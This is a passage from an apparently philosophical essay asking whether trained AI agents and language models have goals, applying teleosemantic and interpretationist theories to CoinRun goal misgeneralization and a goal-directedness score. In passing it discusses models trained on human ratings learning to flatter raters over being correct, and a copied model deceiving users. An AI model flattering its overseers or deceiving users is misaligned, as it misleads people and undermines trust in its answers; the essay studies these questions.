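In the corridor from earlier, with squares s0, s1 and g, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering g, and γ = 0.9. All the estimates start at 0, and for simplicity each update corrects the whole error. The first time the agent enters g from s1, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for that move becomes 1. The next time it moves from s0 to s1, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for that move becomes 0.9. The agent now favours moving from s0 to s1, although that move has never earned a reward, because it leads to a square from which the agent can enter g.

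According to Butlin, a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs by a process that is sensitive to the *instrumental value* of those outputs. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Learning which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. Planning with a model that a programmer supplied doesn't qualify either, because the system hasn't learned anything. A reinforcement learning agent keeps its goals after its developers freeze the weights, because those goals depend on how its dispositions arose.

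Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word have no goals. In training, each input came from a fixed body of text, so the model's predictions could not affect its later inputs. Steering towards a good later position could be useful only when the model generates text, because each word it produces then becomes part of its input.

That verdict covers few of the systems people use today. In 2022 Butlin treated reinforcement learning as something developers sometimes added. OpenAI has used it, with a reward model, on its language models since GPT-3.5. Developers now also use it to train models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, and these models clearly meet Butlin's condition. A model that gets one score for a complete answer is a less clear case. If each word is an output, earlier words change later inputs and the model can learn to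 exploit this. If the whole answer is a single output, the set-up looks more like the slot machines. The theory needs a principled way to decide what counts as one output, since otherwise whether a chatbot has goals could depend on how we describe its training.

### What training selected for in CoinRun

Suppose the CoinRun network contains a state that becomes active near the right-hand end of a level and helps keep the agent running to the right. Nobody has identified such a state, but applying the theories requires an example.

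The first question is what the reward depended on. The code rewarded the agent for touching the coin and would have given no reward for reaching a bare wall. If the designers had removed the coins and left the walls, training would not have preserved the habit of running right. On Millikan's theory, this favours the coin. Using the state led to reward only when there was a coin at the end of the run, so the state means something like "coin this way" and is false when the coin is elsewhere. David Papineau's version applies directly to goals. Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it, which here would be getting the coin.

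Training can favour a state only for responding to things the network could respond to. Making the coin invisible hardly affected Shah and colleagues' agent. Unless the coin had more effect earlier in training, training can't have favoured the state for responding to coins. On Neander's theory, the state must then be about the wall or some other sign that the level is ending, and it is true whenever that sign is present.

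Applying Millikan's and Neander's theories to the critic's estimates of future reward gives opposite results. The training algorithm used these estimates, and they helped it only to the extent that reward actually followed, so on Millikan's theory a high estimate at a wall with no coin is false. But the critic responded to the end of the level rather than the coin, so on Neander's theory the same estimate is correct.

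| Theory | What matters in the history | Content in CoinRun | Agent at the wall, coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What had to be true for using the state to help | Coin | State is false |
| Neander | What training favoured the mechanism for responding to | Wall or other sign of the end | State is true |
| Papineau, on desires | The effect that led training to favour the desire | Getting the coin | Desire is unsatisfied |
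| Butlin | The feedback that learning worked to increase | Reward | Agent does badly by its own goal |

These answers conflict less than they seem to. Neander's theory is about perception, so someone could hold that the agent perceives walls and wants coins. Papineau's account of belief would connect the two, since it takes a belief's content to be whatever must be true for the action it produces to satisfy the desire. On this account, an agent that wants the coin and runs to the far end believes that the coin is there. When the designers move the coin, the agent's belief becomes false but its goal stays the same.

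It seems odd to attribute beliefs about coins to an agent that shows no sign of noticing them. Millikan could reply that a tortoise sees its dinner as food even though nutritional value is invisible. But the tortoise stops when it reaches the food, whereas Koch and colleagues' agents went straight through the wall whenever they could. Perhaps the policy represents neither the coin nor the wall and is little more than a habit of pressing right while avoiding obstacles. Such a habit could have the function of getting coins without representing anything, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

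### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Many alignment researchers would dispute the table's last row. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's dispositions but is usually not the agent's goal. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reinforcement, on this account it still has no apparent reason to press the button itself, because training has never reinforced thoughts about getting reinforcement and pressing the button would leave the trash where it is.

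Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet few animals aim at it, so selecting for something doesn't necessarily make it the agent's goal.

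Most teleosemanticists can agree with this. They do not think the frog's state is about the frog's number of descendants, although natural selection depended on that number. Likewise, reward can determine which habits survive without being their purpose. Teleosemanticists would dispute only the part about red objects. "Selection for" is a causal notion, and if the code checks whether the agent has reached the goal but never checks colour, redness did not cause the reward. The network might still have used redness to find the goal, but then redness would be a cue, like the small dark shape the frog responds to.

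Turner's argument is more of a problem for Butlin, who explains an agent's outputs by their contribution to reward. But Butlin presents this as a theory of the standard by which an agent's behaviour counts as successful, not of having a goal in mind, and an agent can be subject to a standard it never thinks about. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, a LessWrong post that responds to Turner, also separates the states an agent aims for from the measure of its success. I think these two senses of "goal" are easy to confuse, and that someone trying to predict a system's behaviour usually needs to know which states it aims for.

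In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted that training would make the task itself the system's goal. He argued that a system that understands its situation well will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, unless the reward matches the task perfectly, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want the task first, while task and reward still coincided, and then deliberately avoid situations that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible where reward and task differ slightly all the time. For example, a model trained on human ratings can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like.

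Teleosemantics gives its clearest answers when the reward is faulty, because the training history then includes cases where pursuing reward and doing the intended task led to different results. In CoinRun the reward matched the task perfectly, so pursuing reward and pursuing the coin never diverged in training. With human ratings, the record contains many cases in which a flattering answer beat a correct one, and each time training favoured pleasing the rater over being correct.

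### Same weights, different pasts

Suppose a second team trains an agent on the same CoinRun levels, but its code rewards the agent for reaching the last square and ignores the coin. The coin is always in the last square, so both agents receive the same rewards at the same times. If the teams use the same starting weights and random seed, every update will be identical, and so will the finished networks.

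On Millikan's theory these two agents represent different things. When the coin moves and they both run past it, the first has made an error and the second has done exactly what it should. But no test of their behaviour or their weights could tell them apart. (On Neander's theory they represent the same things, because both networks learned to respond to the same cues, and Butlin's theory also gives them the same goal.)

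This is a milder version of a famous objection to teleosemantics. Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that assembles an exact physical copy of him. Swampman talks like Davidson and could fool his family, but no process of selection produced him, so on a historical theory his states have no functions or content, and he has no beliefs. Many people find that absurd. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the problem as especially relevant to artificial systems, which have no evolutionary history. Counting training as selection solves the problem for ordinary AI systems, but not for the duplicates.

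Some defenders try to weaken the intuition. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling an exact copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing at anything, though we might want to call it broken. Others argue that teleosemantics is a theory of what content really is, as chemistry is a theory of what water really is. A different liquid that looked and tasted like water wouldn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. According to the LessWrong post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Papineau adds that the theory has to account only for the actual world, not for every case we can imagine.

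Papineau's reply works less well for AI, because Swampman will never exist but two teams could already run the experiment with the last square. A teleosemanticist can still say that the agents differ, as two identical banknotes differ if one is a forgery. The difference would be real, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what either agent will do next.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests a way to keep most of the theory without the history. A thing is *historically* optimized if a past process optimized it, and *structurally* optimized if treating it as optimized predicts it well. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized to match the world, so they can have content. But by the same standard, so can specks of gas that briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2". The post accepts that both options have a drawback, since requiring history denies content to Swampman's thoughts and dropping it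 allows content in the gas. It also points out that Swampman's brain would immediately start improving its own thoughts, which would soon give them a history. A network with frozen weights can't improve itself in this way, except perhaps in what it works out while running.

A commenter, James Diacoumis, proposed excluding the gas by requiring a producer and a consumer in the right arrangement, whatever their origins. That would give the two CoinRun agents the same content, but it drops the historical part of the theory by making content depend on present organisation.

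Butlin discusses a more practical kind of duplicate, a second system trained by supervised learning to copy what a reinforcement learning agent does in every state. It behaves the same way as the agent, but its training was never sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin concludes that the copy isn't an agent and has no goals. Instrumental relationships explain its outputs only because they helped to produce the data it learned from.

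Developers do train models to imitate other models' outputs, so this case arises in practice. If the original agent had learned to deceive its users and the copy deceived them in the same situations, being told that the copy has no goals would not be very reassuring. A teleosemanticist could avoid this conclusion by treating imitation as a kind of inheritance, so that the copy gets its goals from the original as a child's heart gets its function from its ancestors' hearts, but Butlin doesn't do this.

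### Several links in one chain

The frog dispute is part of a more general problem. Selection usually favours a trait for a series of effects, each of which leads to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it live on higher ground, where it finds better grass in summer and so becomes healthier. Each of these effects helped to cause the gene's selection, so insisting that selection is causal doesn't determine which one is the function.

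CoinRun has a similar chain. The network responds to some pattern on the screen, which leads it to press right. Pressing right brings it to the end of the level, where it touches the coin, and this produces reward. Each step happens in order to bring about the next, at least in the sense that hearts beat in order to move blood.

A theory can try to pick one link as the thing represented, but it is hard to pick the right one. On Millikan's theory, if the frog's state means whatever had to be true for snapping to help, then perhaps it means "food that isn't infected, with no crow standing nearby". The CoinRun agent might similarly represent a coin that it can reach before time runs out. Neander's approach has trouble in the other direction. The frog responds to flies by responding to light on its retina, so she has to explain why its state doesn't represent the light. Neander answers that the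 visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. But if the state represents the end and not the means, it isn't obvious why it represents the small dark object and not the food. Neander's reason is that the frog isn't sensitive to food as such, but critics doubt that this solves the problem.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that we stop trying to pick a single content for the frog's state. After decades of argument, philosophers still disagree about which answer a good theory should give, let alone how to reach it. Those who want content to make sense of behaviour prefer "food", and those who want it to reflect what the animal can discriminate prefer "small, dark, moving thing". Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that both answers are right. On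 this view, the frog's history gives its state several standards of correctness, and which of them to call "the content" is only a verbal question.

This indeterminacy is limited. The frog's state does not mean "air-gun pellet" or "distant helicopter", because those played no part in its ancestors' success. Bergman compares it to the vagueness of "bald", which has unclear cases but definitely doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman concludes that indeterminacy and vagueness are probably different phenomena, but still defends the indeterminacy. A state with several contents can still be wrong, make sense of the behaviour it causes, and carry information about the world.

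Bergman's argument concerns states that describe the world and sets desires aside, so applying it to goals is a further step. If we take that step, the CoinRun agent's goal is indeterminate between reaching the end, getting the coin and perhaps a few others, while its history excludes avoiding coins or dying quickly. That seems to me a fair description of what the training record supports, but it is much less useful here than it is for the frog. Bergman imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence meaning either "fly over there" or "small, dark, moving thing over there" and can still act on it, because flies and small, dark, moving things usually go together where frogs live. Goal misgeneralization happens in exactly the situations where the candidate goals call for different behaviour.

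### Errors in predictions

In the LessWrong dialogue, John draws a practical lesson from teleosemantics. Suppose a network has a pattern of activity that stands for horses but sometimes comes on by mistake for cows at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations may conclude that the pattern stands for a mixture of horses and cows. To avoid this error, John suggests that researchers study what training optimized the pattern for as well as what it does now. He doesn't claim that this is the right theory of function, only that it addresses the problem.

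Several commenters were unconvinced. One asked how past selection could count against lighting up for cows at night if none of the observer's ancestors had ever seen one, since none would have suffered for the mistake. Similarly, ordinary CoinRun training never included a displaced coin, so it never penalised running past one. A teleosemanticist can reply that a content needs support from past successes, and that cows at night contributed to none of them. This reply works for the cow but less well for the wall, which was present at every success and may have helped the agent find its way.

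Another commenter pointed out that selection acts on a network as a whole. A cat detector that also responds to raccoons might do no harm if later parts of the network correct the error, and training would then put no pressure on the detector to improve. So even a complete record of training may not determine a clear function for each part. The researcher's tools may also pick out a pattern that responds to raccoons when the one the network actually uses does not.

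The most basic objection was that we can find errors without knowing a state's origins, because errors show up in predictions. Suppose the person at the window turns on a flashlight and sees a cow. If they confidently expected a horse, they were wrong. If they thought brown fur and black and white patches were equally likely, perhaps their state really did mean "horse or cow at night". We can distinguish these cases by what the person expects to see, without knowing anything about their ancestors.

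CoinRun's critic makes this objection look quite strong. At a wall with no coin, the critic estimates a high future reward and no reward comes. We can see that this is an error without settling the dispute between Millikan and Neander. But we can call it an error only if the critic's output is an estimate of reward. The obvious reason to think it is one is historical, since training adjusted the output to match the rewards that followed. Errors in the policy are even harder to identify, because it outputs moves rather than explicit predictions that could turn out false. We have to decide what its goal was before we can say that it was wrong to run past the coin.

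## The view that the best interpretation fixes the goal

Two CoinRun agents with identical weights would make the same moves in any level, even if their teams wrote different reward code. Interpretationists would say that such agents have the same goal, since on their view a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of what it does. A copy that learned to imitate a reinforcement learning agent would also have the original's goals, because attributing those goals to the copy is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. (Interpretationists don't all ignore the past. Davidson, who invented Swampman, helped to found the view, but thought that a creature needs some history of dealing with things before it can think about them.)

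### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) asks how anyone could understand a speaker without already knowing anything about the speaker's language or beliefs. In one of Davidson's examples, Kurt says "Es regnet". If Kurt is usually right about the weather, and accepts this sentence when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If he were usually wrong, the same behaviour would suggest that the sentence means it isn't raining. The interpreter has to work out what Kurt means and what he believes at the same time, and a strange guess about one can always be made to fit his behaviour by a strange guess about the other.

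Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson later called the name a misnomer, because the interpreter needs some such assumption to begin interpreting Kurt at all and isn't making it out of kindness.

Different desires can explain the same behaviour if they are paired with different beliefs. The CoinRun agent might want to reach the end of the level, or it might want the coin and believe the coin is there.

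David Lewis (1974), in another essay called "Radical Interpretation", asks which facts could settle such questions. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. We then have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's constraints apply even to an agent that doesn't speak. The *rationalization* principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of charity requires that Karl believe roughly what someone with his history of evidence ought to believe, and perhaps want what such a person ought to want.

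Rationalization excludes the reading that the corridor agent hates moving right and always does what it hates. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour and simplicity cannot exclude that reading, and concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions. Lewis's constraints are such assumptions, but for an interpretationist they are part of what it is to have a goal, not just an observer's guesses about a goal that exists independently of them.

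Charity is harder to apply to CoinRun. An agent that can see a coin in the middle of the level ought to believe that the coin is there, which counts against saying that it wants the coin and expects to find it at the end. But making the coin invisible hardly affected Shah and colleagues' agent, so perhaps it never learned to recognise coins by sight. An agent that wants coins but can't recognise them has good reason to run to the far right if it has always bumped into one there. The "wants the coin" reading fits less well with the agent that jumped against the right-hand wall forever, since that agent had plenty of evidence that there was no coin at the wall. Saying that it wanted to go right explains the jumping without attributing a stubborn false belief to it.

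Lewis later decided, in the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that his original statement of the problem was too individualistic, because interpreting Karl also requires facts about others of his kind. It isn't obvious what kind a trained network belongs to. The natural candidate is the set of networks that the same training procedure would produce, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such networks can prefer different colours just because their random seeds differed. Interpreting each network by what is typical of the group would give the wrong prediction for the unusual ones.

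### The best interpreter and actual observers

Daniel Dennett's version of the view is based on prediction. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its design if we assume each part works as intended. It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out which move it should make. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. If we can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, on Dennett's view the system really has beliefs and desires.

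Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a reason to think goals are more than useful fictions. It argues that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. In an earlier example of Dennett's, Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move to place an order for shares. They still miss something real if they don't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

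Simon Goldstein makes a similar point in a comment on pauldfr's Substack. Tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of the geological data, and nobody calls them "as if" objects. On the view he defends with Harvey Lederman, beliefs and desires likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour.

The best interpretation needn't be one that anyone has thought of. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), judge an explanation of behaviour by its accuracy, its power to predict in many independently specifiable circumstances, and its ease of use. Someone in the ancient world might have thought that apples fall because they want to reach the ground. They would have been wrong, because this explanation, though easy to use, gives no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall and so predicts very little. Likewise,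 someone who talked for an hour with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, might insist that it had beliefs. They would be wrong too, because describing ELIZA as a kind of lookup table better predicts its mistakes.

So Koch and colleagues do not get to decide what their key-collecting agent wanted just because they built it. Either their description of its goal or adamShimi's could turn out to be worse in situations that nobody has tried. An ideal interpreter who knew everything the agent would do could compare the two properly. (There might still be a tie. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the tradition that began with W. V. Quine denies that there is ever a uniquely correct interpretation.)

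Ease of use is hard to define without bringing back an actual observer. We can't use atomic physics to predict whether a friend will want coffee, but Dennett's Martians could. A CoinRun network is so small that anyone with a computer can predict its moves perfectly by running a copy. An interpretationist can reply that running a copy doesn't reveal what the agent's moves in different levels have in common, just as the Martians' physics doesn't reveal what different ways of placing an order for shares have in common. That seems right, but people and Martians might still notice different patterns.

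### Natural goals and gerrymandered ones

The goal "get the coin in the levels used for training, and reach the right-hand end in all others" fits the CoinRun agent's behaviour, both in training and with a displaced coin, about as well as "go right" does. An agent with this goal would be acting rationally. Philosophers call such goals *gerrymandered* because their boundaries seem to be drawn only to fit the data.

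To exclude them, Lewis argues in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more *natural* than others. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, having negative charge is a far more natural property than the artificial one shared by everything that either has negative charge or belongs to a spoon. If two interpretations fit equally well, the one that uses more natural properties is a better candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* describes this as an essential part of Lewis's explanation of how thoughts come to have reasonably determinate contents. In one of Lewis's own examples, we should attribute to people a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

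Scholars disagree about how naturalness helps determine the best interpretation. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* treats it as a constraint on what words mean, in addition to fit, while *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the orthodox reading of Lewis. In the example about long life, the constraint looks like part of charity, since a reasonable person wouldn't have the stranger desire.

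Lewis took naturalness to be an objective feature of the world. He thought the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the further they are from these. This gives little help in deciding whether a system playing a video game has coins or walls as its goal, since both are patterns of coloured pixels.

Judging naturalness by what seems natural to people is easier, but it could mislead us about the network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents detected their targets through one colour channel of the image. An agent that relied on the green channel might head for anything green, yellow or white. People have no ordinary word for that group of colours, so the goal looks artificial, but it might predict the agent's choices better than "yellow" does.

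The remaining option is to ask what is natural for the network. One could count the parameters it would need to represent a goal, or look for the features it actually uses. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour can't use that information, but Lewis can, because his interpreter is allowed to know about all of Karl's parts. The verdict then depends on the network's insides as well as its behaviour, so two networks that behave alike could have different goals.

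### A numerical score for goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. (A utility function gives a number to each outcome, as a reward function does.)

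To make predictions from a utility function U, we have to allow for agents that pursue it badly. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. In settings like the corridor, each of these policies is a softened version of the optimal one, with its own value of β, the measure of how reliably an agent chooses well. If Π is the set of all these policies, the score of the actual policy π is

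MEG(π) = max E [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the maximum is over every π′ in Π, and the sum is over the agent's decisions D. Pa stands for what the agent observes before a decision, and n is the number of available moves. The expression in round brackets compares the probability that π′ gives to the agent's move with the probability from a random guess. E is the average over what the agent, following π, actually does.

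Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right. U gives a higher value to going right, and the agent does so 90% of the time. If we predict that it goes right with probability p, the average log probability of its moves is 0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.9, where it equals −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325. A random guess, with p = ½, gives log ½ = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

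| How often the agent takes the better move | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

An agent that took the better move only 10% of the time would also score 0.37, because reliably getting the worse outcome is just as unlikely to be an accident as reliably getting the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

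The score can't separate two utility functions that give the same values to everything the agent could reach, because both lead to the same predictions. If they agree only on what the agent did reach, their scores can differ. Suppose an agent at a fork always goes right. U gives 1 for the right-hand outcome and 0 for the left, while V gives 1 for both. U scores 0.69 and V scores 0, because an agent pursuing V would have no reason to prefer going right. A third function that agrees with U on every state on both branches would get the same score as U, and more data from this fork wouldn't separate them.

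Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are tied in this way across CoinRun's training levels.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about chains of effects, which were a problem for teleosemantics. Suppose the agent's moves affect a later result only through an earlier one, and nothing else links the moves to the later result. Then the best goal defined by the earlier result scores at least as high as the best goal defined by the later one. In CoinRun's training levels, the moves affected whether the agent touched the coin only by changing its position. So no goal about touching the coin can score higher than the best goal about position, and someone who thinks the agent wanted the coin needs other evidence.

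The best interpretation can also be narrower than the reward function. On a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues gave optimal agents a goal region of one to four squares along each of two edges. As the region grew, the agents' goal-directedness score for the actual reward fell, because it became easier to earn that reward by accident. When the researchers searched over many possible utility functions, the score stayed high, because an agent that heads for the nearest rewarded squares looks strongly directed at just those squares. An agent can also collect coins by accident, so the displaced coins that Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected were weak evidence that coins were its goal.

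Someone still has to choose which variables the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. But if we leave out a variable that the agent's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that the score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical and conclude that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder.

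### Which situations have to fit?

The score also depends on which situations we include. In a hypothetical, simplified CoinRun, every level is a single fork, and the end of the level is always on the right. The agent goes right 90% of the time, wherever the coin is.

| Share of levels with the coin on the left | Score for "the coin" | Score for "the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
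| 10% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.37, for avoiding it | 0.37 |

The agent's policy is the same in every row. When a tenth of the levels have the coin on the left, the agent goes towards the coin 82% of the time, so taking the coin as its goal still predicts its moves fairly well. When half of them do, knowing where the coin is doesn't help predict its moves at all. When the coin is always on the left, the best prediction based on the coin is that the agent avoids it.

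Lewis and Dennett would both reject an interpretation that covered only the training levels. Lewis's interpreter knows what Karl would have done in other circumstances, and Dennett's strategy has to work reliably and widely. For such an interpretationist, the test with the displaced coin gave evidence about a goal the agent had all along. The researchers froze its weights before the test, so it was already disposed to run past a displaced coin while it was collecting coins in training. Similarly, "go right" would have been a better interpretation than "get to the wall" even if nobody had thought of building the level with a wall that the agent could walk through.

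On Millikan's theory, the agent made an error when it ran past the coin, but an interpretationist who attributes the goal "go right" would say it succeeded.

The critic remains a difficulty for this view. An interpreter who considers only the agent's moves can ignore the critic's estimates, but one who counts those estimates as part of what the system does has to make sense of both, and may not find one goal that fits.

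An interpretation that covers more situations isn't always better. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent got stuck and did nothing coherent when its view was upside down. If an interpretation had to fit many such situations, no goal would predict much of the agent's behaviour, and the agent would have none. People also behave incoherently when drunk or half asleep, but we still think they have goals. So an interpretationist has to give more weight to some situations than to others. Teleosemantics was attractive partly because it seemed to explain which conditions were good ones for an animal, and interpretationism needs a substitute for that explanation.

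MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal might be one that keeps predicting a system's behaviour as conditions change, while a spurious goal predicts it only in some conditions, perhaps because it correlates with the true one. They leave this idea to future work. This test would rule out "the coin" as the true goal in CoinRun, because predictions based on it fail once the coin is moved. But every goal presumably fails under some change, so someone must still decide which changes matter.

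### Interpreting language models

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists already have a good case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for a list of Lu's features. It might answer that Lu is human, does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle we could explain this answer from the training data and the weights, but nobody could use that explanation to predict it. Assuming that the model believes Lu is a French history professor makes the answer much easier to predict.

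Lederman and Mahowald don't expect progress in interpretability to undermine this case, because they think the mechanisms it uncovers will be as impractical for everyday prediction as neuroscience is for predicting people. They also stress that attributing beliefs and desires is a modest claim, since many philosophers think spiders and fish have them, and on this view having them doesn't require consciousness.

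They find further evidence in names that models invent. A model asked for a story might introduce "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. The theory applies unchanged if the model has intentions. Otherwise, we need a new theory of names or a reason to deny that the name refers to anyone.

Attributing a goal requires more than attributing a belief about Lu. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Showing such a disposition takes a range of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a language-model agent whose many conversations in one day lead to a Valentine's Day party. If the agent didn't want the party, little would unify those conversations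 or explain why the party gradually took shape.

Coding agents now provide stronger evidence. They break an objective into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that it is natural to describe this in terms of goals, but they point out that the user's prompt supplies the objective and that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. The source of the goal doesn't seem to matter much to an interpretationist, since an employee who adopts an employer's objective still has a goal. A more serious complication is that training, hidden instructions and the user's request all influence the agent at once. If they produce a mix of dispositions with no clear order of priority, the agent may have no coherent set of desires.

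Goldstein and Lederman develop the view for chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman require a theory of what a model believes and wants to score best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. People who reject interpretationism can still use such a theory for prediction. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the states that such a theory attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires.

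### Are language models coherent enough?

Strange enough beliefs and desires can rationalize any behaviour. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that attributing them to a system is therefore useful only if we have a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do, and the system comes close enough to meeting it. If the system's responses to one situation indicate nothing about its responses to another, it has no beliefs at all. Language models can respond quite differently to slightly different prompts, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires.

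Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that some incoherence is unavoidable. A language model chooses words according to how probable they are as a continuation of the text. Suppose it assigns a 40% chance to Red winning a match, 40% to Blue winning and 20% to a draw, and its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether something will happen matches the chance it assigns. If it always gives the most probable answer, it will deny that Red will win, deny that Blue will win, and affirm that one of them will. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it will give this combination about 29% of the time when asked the three questions separately.

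A human forecaster might give the same three answers and mean "probably" each time, so this example isn't very damaging. Goldstein's results about choices are more worrying. A model that picks whichever description of an action is most probable will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could charge it a small fee for each exchange and repeat the cycle until it has no money left. Goldstein says that training with human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still selects its words by probability.

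This is an argument against ideal rationality, which people don't have either. Lederman and Mahowald point out that we explain shivering and slips of the tongue without mentioning anyone's desires, but don't conclude that people have no desires. They accept that a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs, but some inconsistency is compatible with having beliefs. Researchers can measure how inconsistent a given model is. Wilder reports that in simple decision tasks, strong language models come close to the pattern that beliefs should produce, in which the model's stated belief accounts for all of the facts' influence on its choice.

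Another reply is that critics should look for coherence within a single conversation rather than across several. Goldstein's results mainly concern questions put to a model in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account, so there may be an agent that exists only as long as the conversation does. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a user asks for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, and the agent that plays chess wants to win but has no interest in poetry. Chalmers also ties quasi-agents to individual conversations.

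Keeling and Street (2026) defend the related view that the characters language models simulate can have minds of their own. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who objects that several models may help produce one conversation, leaving no lasting thing for the mind to belong to. An interpretationist has less reason to worry about this, because a pattern in behaviour can continue while the machinery producing it changes.

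Dividing a model into many agents makes each one easier to interpret, partly because each interpretation has less to cover. By the same method, one could say that CoinRun training produced an agent that wanted coins, and that a different agent, which wanted to reach the end, appeared whenever the designers moved the coin. This would fit the data but be useless for predicting what happens in a new level. The division is more reasonable for language models, because different conversations give them different information and instructions. Even so, a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour next week needs to know which agents it tends to produce and when, and interpreting one conversation at a time doesn't show that.

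Goldstein and Levinstein also consider that the instability may be only apparent. A model might contradict itself across conversations because it has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves that goal. The contradictions would then be evidence that the model lies rather than that it lacks beliefs. This could be true of some models, but "pleasing the user" fits almost any answer unless we can say in advance what would please a particular user. Researchers can test this explanation by giving the model reliable information about what the user wants to hear and checking whether its answers change to match.

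Coherence inside the network wouldn't necessarily help if the outputs remained incoherent. Goldstein argues that internal probabilities count as beliefs only if they combine with desires to produce action, and that in a language model they produce words without reference to desire. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about examining the network's internals. They think the question will be easier for philosophers who identify beliefs and desires with internal representations. Researchers can inspect every part of a network, while behavioural evidence is much more limited than it is for humans.

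## The view that use inside the system fixes the goal

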